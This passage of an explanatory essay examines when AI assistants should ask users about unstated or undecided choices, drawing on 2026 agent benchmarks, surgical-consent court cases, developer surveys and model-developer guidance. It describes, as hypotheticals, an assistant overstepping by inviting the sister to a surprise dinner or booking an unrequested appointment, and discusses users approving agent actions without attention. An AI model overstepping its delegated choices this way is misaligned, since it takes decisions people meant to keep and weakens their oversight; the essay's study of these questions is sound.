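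More recent programs make the same basic comparison. The program in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) asks only if its best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is worth more than its best action. It estimates these values by generating several candidate questions and actions, so it can raise the surprise only if one of the questions it generates is about it.

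### The cost of an interruption

How much a question disrupts the user depends on when the assistant asks it. In Horvitz's analysis, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more confident before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act with less confidence. Horvitz also measured how long people looked at an email before they were ready for help with scheduling. The time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

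*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured how hard it is for them to recover from a badly timed one.

A person who supervises several assistants at once has less attention for each. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time the person spends answering, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent can ask, search existing records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

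In this model, an agent can have reason to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because the person can reply while it works. For example, an assistant could ask about the cake on Wednesday and compare restaurants until the user replies. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each task separately can always put the waiting questions in the best order. Their rule, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules in 864 simulated cases.

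Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. If *r* is the probability that the answer is in the records, and *a* is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

r × a × (1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − r + r × (1 − a)ᵏ)

With both *r* and *a* at 0.5, the chance of success is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. Each failed search makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. When an assistant looks through old emails for the user's decision about the surprise, there is nothing to find, but the assistant can't know that until it has searched for a while or asked.

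The model fits undecided details less well once the agent has asked, because Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly as soon as they attend to the question. A user who wants to ring the sister's husband first would need to leave the question unanswered for a while after reading it.

### Experiments with deleted details

To measure the value of asking, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of complete office, coding and tool-use tasks by deleting one or two details from each. They ran agents on these versions to see whether the deletions mattered, then let the agents question a simulated user. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its best judgment about anything else.

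Asking helped a lot when the agents did it. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tool-use tasks within three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions when it couldn't ask and 78% when it could. On the coding tasks, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts at the coding tasks and didn't improve.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points,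 less than half as much per question as the first 124. A short note in the prompt was enough to make the agent more selective, but the researchers didn't weigh the gains against the user's time.

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the incomplete tasks to test when an answer is most useful. They prevented the agents from asking and supplied the missing detail themselves, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the complete task normally took. Across more than 6,000 runs, the effect of timing depended on what was missing. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

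| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

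In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 steps, supplying the goal 10% of the way through (after the first or second step) was almost as good as supplying it at the start. By 70%, the benefit had gone. One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and agents that received the right format halfway through had often already built their work around the wrong one. The top row is based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

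In the paper's coding tasks, late clarification still helped, plausibly because an agent can usually go back and edit code. An agent that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for one that never learned of it, and late information about goals helped too. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none.

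The researchers attribute the general pattern to commitment. The more steps an agent has taken that depend on the missing detail, the less an answer can still change. This explanation fits the dinner well. The user can change the flowers on Friday, but asking about the surprise is useless once the sister has received her invitation.

In a separate set of 300 office sessions, the agents could choose to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt had warned that critical information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals. They may be right, but the evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, the timing of information about goals made no clear difference.

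### Which questions help

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what agents should ask about. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and tested an agent on 700 of the resulting tasks. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, averaging over the combinations in which it could be present. Details of the error, such as the message on the screen, seemed to contribute most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

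A question about something important is no use if the person can't answer it. The questions that users could answer tended to ask for something specific that they could see or do, such as the text of an error message or the version of Python. Questions about the program's internal workings tended to fail. The researchers rewarded a small model for asking useful, answerable questions without repeating itself. The agent solved 36.8% of 250 tasks when the small model asked the questions and 35.6% when GPT-5 did, a difference of three tasks. The small model also asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers left out the reward for answerability, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% the agent reached with no questions.

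These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones still have trouble. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. An operator knew facts that were missing from the records. When the models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask the operator.

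Tang and colleagues could calculate exactly whether a fact was worth asking about. They found the plan whose worst result was least bad across two cases, one in which the fact held and one in which it didn't. If one plan was best in both cases, the fact didn't matter. In one task, it mattered that the first vehicle had to return by 10:00, but not that the second had to return by 10:40. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. On the largest tasks, this slight preference disappeared.

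One way the test is harder than ordinary conversation is that the operator answers only questions about particular objects. A user planning a dinner might well answer "Is there anything else I should know?" by mentioning the allergy, but the operator would give no useful reply.

Agents were also poor at deciding when to ask in other recent tests. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information and 4% to 24% when they had to judge whether to ask for missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all the models, only 24% of questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had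 already stated.

Agents may be most likely to ask when they get stuck. In the 20,160 runs of *AM-Bench*, unclear or missing goals often stopped agents from finishing. Unclear or missing constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but they lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points. *AM-Bench* estimates that answers to the agents' questions would mostly help agents finish tasks and would leave most violations in place. An assistant arranging the dinner could overlook the surprise in the same way, because nothing stops it from inviting thirteen people.

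### Why these experiments say little about undecided details

In all the experiments with deleted details, somebody wrote down the answer before the agent began, so they study unsaid details.

Some of the test designs would even count against an assistant that raised an undecided choice. If the agent asked about one, Pu and colleagues' simulated user would tell it to use its best judgment, which is what someone would say about a detail they don't care about. Vijayvargiya and colleagues classify a question as unanswerable if the answer isn't in the full report of the fault. Avoiding such questions is sensible when repairing software, since the person reporting a fault usually can't supply what the report doesn't contain. But a model rewarded for avoiding them might learn never to ask whether a birthday dinner should be a surprise, which is one of the few questions that only the user can settle.

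The simulated user in *PersonaCUABench* was not meant to go beyond the written answers, but 78% of its replies to agents added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. A person who hasn't decided may also make up an answer on the spot, or may say they need time. A simulator that always answers can't show how often people would do either.

Even when people know the answer, they are less likely than simulated users to state it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model playing the same part left out the fact only 7% of the time. Estimates of a question's value may therefore be too high when they come from simulated users that explain everything.

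### Asking programmers to make decisions

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying undecided details. Aporia is a program that asks programmers yes-or-no questions about a feature's design before an AI agent writes the code. For a website that manages conference submissions, one question is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment, ignore the question or make a decision that Aporia hasn't asked about. Aporia keeps the decisions in an editable list and writes tests to check that the code follows them.

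Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that used the same language model. The tasks were open-ended. One was to decide who could see which information about a paper, and the researchers had no correct design in mind.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in response to a question, since Claude Code asked few. The first figure is approximate because the researchers divided people's messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand. Nine participants said Aporia raised matters they had not thought of.

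Participants then described how their feature behaved, without looking at it, and the researchers compared each description with the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described were wrong when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. When the survey asked participants to explain their designs, seven began to doubt the ones they had made with Claude Code. One said they had not been careful enough when approving the plan. The researchers saw no such doubts about the designs made with Aporia.

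Ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success did not differ significantly between the two programs. This is encouraging, since so many questions could be tiring, but a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Each session also had a fixed length, so the ratings don't show whether people would willingly spend extra time on the questions in their own work.

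The lower error rate is good evidence that people understood their designs better. It doesn't show that they made better decisions, or that the questions alone were responsible, because Aporia also gave them the list and the tests. Some of the decisions were probably details that participants already had in mind but hadn't stated. One participant had a question in mind and then found that Aporia had already asked it. Another first assumed that only administrators reviewed papers, then thought about it and concluded that anyone could, which looks more like making a decision than reporting one.

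People can also answer without deciding much. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have said no to a limit of three reviewers per paper, but agreed because the existing code already had one. An assistant that asks "Shall I keep this a secret from your sister?" could get the same sort of yes, and would then record a decision the user had barely considered.

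### Questions, options and reversible defaults

An open question such as "What sort of evening do you want?" gives users the most freedom but leaves them most of the work. Early versions of Aporia asked people to write out their own answers, but the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions because these took less effort. DiscoverLLM's simulated users couldn't answer questions about wishes they had not yet discovered, but concrete options helped them. Aporia's yes-or-no questions fall between open questions and concrete options, because each names a possibility that the programmer can accept or reject.

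Options are therefore a good way to raise a choice the user hasn't considered, but they can leave out possibilities. If the assistant offers to invite the sister or to have her husband bring her on a pretext, the user may not think of telling her about the dinner while keeping the guest list secret. Adding a short open question ("or something in between?") leaves room for that idea.

The assistant can also choose for the user, say that it has done so, and make the choice easy to change. Horvitz similarly recommends that programs do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes research agents that state an assumption and proceed from those that show no sign of noticing a gap. Their reports may be otherwise identical, but readers can more easily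 see what to correct when the assumption is stated.

With the earlier numbers, a marked default can be better than a question. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of a restaurant and books it with a note, which takes 1 off the value because the user has to read it. If the booking is wrong, the user notices and gets the right table, but changing the booking takes off another 2. The default is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 8.2, slightly more than the 8 for asking a user who always answers. But the default has to be easy to notice as well as easy to undo. If the user overlooks half the mistakes, and each of those leaves them without a good table and so counts as −2 instead of 8, the value falls to 6.2.

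Tang and colleagues' results give some support to proposing something and letting the user correct it. When the three models that regularly asked questions could revise a rejected plan up to twice, they recovered most of what they had lost on the easy and medium tasks, but much less on the large ones. People often reject a plan without explaining why, so an assistant may need to ask a question after a rejection.

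A default is riskier when the user hasn't decided, because they may go along with it without thinking it through. This hardly matters for the table by the window. For the choice of whether to surprise the sister, the assistant should pick a default that keeps both options open. It can book the restaurant, hold back her invitation and ask the other guests to say nothing for now. The user can still tell her later, whereas inviting her now would rule out a surprise.

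In Tang and colleagues' terms, this plan is good whether or not the dinner is a surprise, so the assistant doesn't need an answer straight away. It will need one eventually, because the sister may make other plans for Saturday, and the longer the secret lasts, the more people have to lie to her. The assistant should therefore mention the choice before it writes to the guests, while the user still has time to ring the husband. It could say, "I've booked the table and haven't told your sister yet. Would she like a surprise? I can hold her invitation until Thursday."

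## Which choices a user hands over and which a user keeps

The user's request mentions neither the table nor the surprise. An assistant that takes the window table has done nothing wrong, but one that invites the sister has overstepped. The user seems to have left the first choice to the assistant but not the second, and the assistant needs a way to tell such choices apart before it acts.

### Picking and choosing

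*Picking and Choosing* (Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, 1977) draws a distinction that explains the easy cases. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it to the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one than none, like a shopper buying one of several identical tins of soup. A helper can take any of the tins without going against the shopper's reasons, because the shopper has no reason to prefer one. So when a user says nothing about a pick, the assistant usually has permission to make it.

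A user who hasn't decided whether to surprise their sister might say "I don't know, either", which sounds like indifference. Joseph Raz's work on options that people can't rank suggests checking whether a slight improvement to one option settles the matter. If the user is indifferent between two restaurant tables, free bread at the window table is reason enough to take it. Free bread wouldn't settle whether to surprise the sister, so the user isn't just picking between equally good options.

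But the distinction doesn't determine who should decide. People often hand over choices they care about, as when a diner who wants a good bottle asks the waiter to choose the wine. They also keep some picks for themselves: the user may find two birthday cards equally nice and still want to be the one who picks the sister's card. An assistant also can't observe indifference directly. Two tables may look interchangeable on a floor plan even though the sister's husband proposed to her at one of them.

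### What two courts made of a patient's silence

A surgeon can face a choice the patient hasn't made while the patient is unconscious. In *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear more thoroughly than he had been able to before, found it in worse condition than the right, and operated on it instead. Her family doctor was in the room and did not object. Mohr sued for battery.

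The court held that a surgeon generally needs the patient's consent, and that skill and good intentions don't replace it, although they can affect the damages. It recognised two situations in which the law would infer consent. One is an emergency, when an unconscious person needs prompt treatment to save life or limb. The other is when a surgeon, during an operation the patient agreed to, discovers an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. The disease in Mohr's left ear was not an immediate danger, and the surgeon had found it by examining that ear separately. The court left it to a jury to decide whether Mohr had implicitly consented.

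The North Carolina Supreme Court was more generous to the surgeon in *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956). While removing a patient's appendix, he found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis in her leg and sued. The court reasoned that both patient and surgeon know a major internal operation allows no final diagnosis until after the incision. It treated consent to such an operation as general unless there was evidence to the contrary. Under general consent, the surgeon may treat a diseased condition in the area of the incision if sound professional judgment requires it, the patient can't consent at the time, and nobody with authority to consent for the patient is immediately available.

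This rule probably wouldn't have protected the surgeon in *Mohr* either, because the left ear is outside the area of an operation on the right ear. The courts differ more over a condition that is in the area of the operation but isn't dangerous. The Minnesota court's exceptions wouldn't clearly cover treating it, but in North Carolina the surgeon could treat it if correct procedure required that.

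An assistant can learn from both cases to ask whether a new question came up within the job or the assistant went looking for it. If an assistant booking a dinner finds that the restaurant needs a menu choice by Thursday, it is in roughly the position of the surgeon in the cyst case. If it reads the user's calendar while booking, notices an overdue dental check-up and makes an appointment, it is closer to the surgeon in the ear case.

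The North Carolina court's reason for leniency applies less often to assistants. Closing the incision and waking the patient to ask would have meant a second operation, but an assistant can usually send a message and wait an hour. The two situations are more alike when the user is on a flight and the restaurant will hold a table for only ten minutes. Even then, the assistant may have been able to ask before take-off whether the terrace would do.

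### Signs that a choice is reserved

These cases and the dinner suggest several signs that a choice is reserved, meaning that the user is entitled to settle it personally or wants to. The choice may be important, impossible to undo, likely to affect other people, or an expression of the user's values. The user may also be easy to ask. Each sign is some evidence that a choice is reserved but is misleading in some cases.

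People sometimes hand over high-stakes choices and keep trivial ones. Patients let the surgeon decide how to stop a sudden bleed, even though their lives may depend on it. Very little depends on whether the sister's card ends with "love" or "lots of love", but the user would still be annoyed to find that the assistant had written the closing.

Whether a choice can be undone doesn't determine who should make it. Customers leave nearly every snip to their hairdresser, though cut hair can't be put back. An assistant has no business rewriting the user's toast, even if the new one is better and the user could restore the old one in seconds. Reversibility only limits the harm when a helper is wrong about who should decide.

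How much a choice affects other people is also an unreliable guide to whether a user will hand it over. Moving the dinner from 7:30 to 7:45 affects eleven guests, but most hosts would let the restaurant do it. The user will want to choose what to wear, though that affects hardly anyone else. Other people matter in a different way when the choice is partly theirs. If the sister's husband is co-hosting the dinner, for example, the surprise is partly his to decide.

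The best of these signs is probably whether a choice expresses the user's values, which explains both the surprise and the card. But people do hand such choices to someone they trust. The user might ask the sister's oldest friend to choose a charity for guests to support instead of buying presents. An assistant may also fail to recognise the values at stake. For example, it may treat the choice between two set menus as a matter of taste when one includes foie gras, which the user objects to.

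A helper who could easily have asked has less excuse for guessing. But some users want help so that they won't be asked. A user who says "Sort out the flowers, I don't want to hear about them" hands over the choice of flowers even if they are easy to reach. Being unable to reach a user doesn't always give a helper permission to choose, even when the stakes are high, because the user may have already decided. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident, believing that she needed it to survive. The woman carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery.

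A more direct question is whether the user would mind not having been asked, even if they liked the result. The diner who enjoys the wine the waiter chose has no complaint, but the user might love the surprise party and still feel that the assistant had no right to arrange it. The signs help an assistant predict the answer, but it will sometimes be wrong because people differ in which choices they want to keep.

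### How much people differ

Wu, Wermke and colleagues measured some of these differences among 203 software developers who use AI coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Stakes therefore seem to matter to most of them, but 35% didn't select the check-in for critical code.

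The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Yet 12% supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

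This is good evidence against one fixed list of activities in which agents may act alone, but it doesn't show that the nature of the choice hardly matters. The remaining 70.3% of the variance could include both measurement error and cases where one developer trusts agents with testing but not planning and another does the reverse. "Testing" also covers both trivial and risky decisions.

People's preferences may depend partly on what has gone wrong for them before. Among developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. The survey was done only once, so it can't establish that bad experiences caused the difference. Its respondents were also used to delegating to machines, and most were answering about their work, where an employer may already have decided who makes which choices.

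*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes in more detail how one person divided the work. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used AI agents to build and run a system that handled a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She could not have written the code herself, so she delegated the programming and much of the technical review. But she approved the plan for each feature, decided which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions, and tried changes on a private copy of the system before letting them go live. The agents had no access to the practice's real data.

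The operator in the healthcare case kept the decisions that would last or affect the running practice, and handed over nearly all those about how the code worked. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a similar division. They want agents to handle low-level actions alone, but to find the moments in a task where paths diverge or a commitment arises and offer those to the user. They note that researchers lack a principled way for agents to find such moments. The operator found them by trial and error over months.

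### Learning what one person wants to keep

If people differ this much, an assistant could try to learn each user's limits. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that tries to do this. Before building it, they surveyed 21 engineers, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones.

Hedwig enforces hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, through a separate program that blocks the forbidden action whatever the language model outputs. It adds softer guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible, to the model's prompt when the guidance seems relevant. Before a rule takes effect, the user sees how Hedwig has classified it.

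For everything else, Hedwig uses a statistical model with 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the change, its security risk, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. Each of the developer's decisions adjusts the model. For example, five approvals of changes to one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, and three refusals make it more likely. A developer can also withdraw a permission without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

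The researchers tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, on two small tasks involving 11 changes. They compared it with Claude Code, which received the same preferences as written rules. Another language model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see.

| Invented developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
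| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig checked in every time the cautious developer wanted it to, but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues consider a missed check-in worse than an extra one, which they say takes about two seconds. That may be right for a small change to code, but a user who has to stop and think could lose much more time. The test is too small to show that learning works better than writing rules, and no real developer took part in it.

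Learning from past approvals also has a limit that a bigger test wouldn't remove. If the user has approved an assistant's last five restaurant bookings unchanged, that is decent evidence that the user is happy to hand over restaurant choices. It is hardly evidence about the surprise, which has never come up before. A model that classifies actions by size and risk could easily group the sister's invitation with the other eleven.

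### What developers tell their models

Companies that train language models also publish guidance on gaps in instructions. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

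*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against following instructions only literally and against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect. But if it predicts that the user will eventually make some choice, it should not act as though the user had already made it. Under this rule, an assistant that was 95% sure the user would choose a surprise would still have to leave the choice to the user.

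According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should also check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when an opportunity comes up that they might want. The Friday cancellation at the sister's favourite restaurant could be one such opportunity, though the compatibility filter in the 1988 architecture would normally have kept it from the user's attention.

The way OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions also determines how a model should treat a user's silence. The October 2025 version distinguishes two kinds of default. Context can implicitly override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, so it still applies when the user says nothing about it. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps both kinds, and that OpenAI has moved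 the principle about controlling and communicating side effects to the user level. Users previously couldn't override that principle. Now they can, but the model shouldn't infer that they have from their mood or history.

OpenAI limits inference in other places too. By default the model approaches questions objectively, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it should not adopt a slant merely because it thinks the user would like it. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a case similar to the dinner. A user who has confided a pregnancy in another conversation asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should leave the pregnancy out. The user never asked for secrecy but would obviously want to choose whom to tell.

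Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants one bug fixed and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Had Mohr's surgeon followed that advice, he would have told her about the left ear when she woke up. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for reasonable ways to avoid stopping, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and to take special care just before a potentially destructive action.

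The two companies would probably want the same behaviour at the dinner, but they differ over how a model should decide on it. A default that only explicit words can override is easier to predict, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for having defaults in 2025. Judgment is more useful when something comes up that no rule mentions, such as the restaurant offering a terrace. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy may be one of the obvious examples, since few people would hesitate over it. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so neither document is evidence of how an assistant will behave.

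Usage records give some idea of which choices users hand over and which they keep. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Wu and colleagues note that in the same records, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. These users seem to have stopped approving each step while keeping control of the work. We can't tell from the records how many choices users wanted to keep but the agent made without asking, because a user who never noticed one had no reason to interrupt.

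### Approval without attention

An assistant can ask about every choice the user meant to keep and still end up making most of them, if the user approves whatever it proposes. A user who presses "yes" without reading the question has hardly made a decision, even though their agreement is on record.

In the survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were only slightly less likely to do this than the rest (61% compared with 67%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

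Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. The figure was 70% among them and 43% among those who didn't know of one. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they received. Someone who delegates a lot may therefore give the least attention to the few choices the agent brings back.

These are self-reported habits, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable. A developer who approves a command this way because they know it is harmless has in effect handed over that choice. The objection applies more strongly to people who think they are checking but aren't.

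Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found both kinds of inattention in interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One said of accepting unchecked work, "I know I am doing it", and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not even realise they were doing it when busy. A third began checking properly only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident.

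Inviting the sister would be an error that is hard to notice. The message would arrive and the guest list would be complete, so nothing would look wrong until the user remembered that the dinner might have been a surprise.

Even an attentive user can decide only on the information available. The operator of the healthcare system kept the final say over what went live, but some of the checks she relied on were misleading. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed, and one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had faults deliberately recreated to see whether her tests caught them.

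Inattention is also a problem for systems that learn from approvals. If a user clicks "yes" five times without reading, an assistant like Hedwig may stop asking. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help, but its test used a history of invented decisions, so it couldn't capture the effect of real inattention.

Asking fewer questions might help, and so might showing people what they are approving. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check, though they may also have been more careful people. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview what an action will change, but leave to future studies whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident. In the dinner example,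 a user who would approve "Send 12 invitations?" without thinking might well stop at "This will tell your sister about the dinner."
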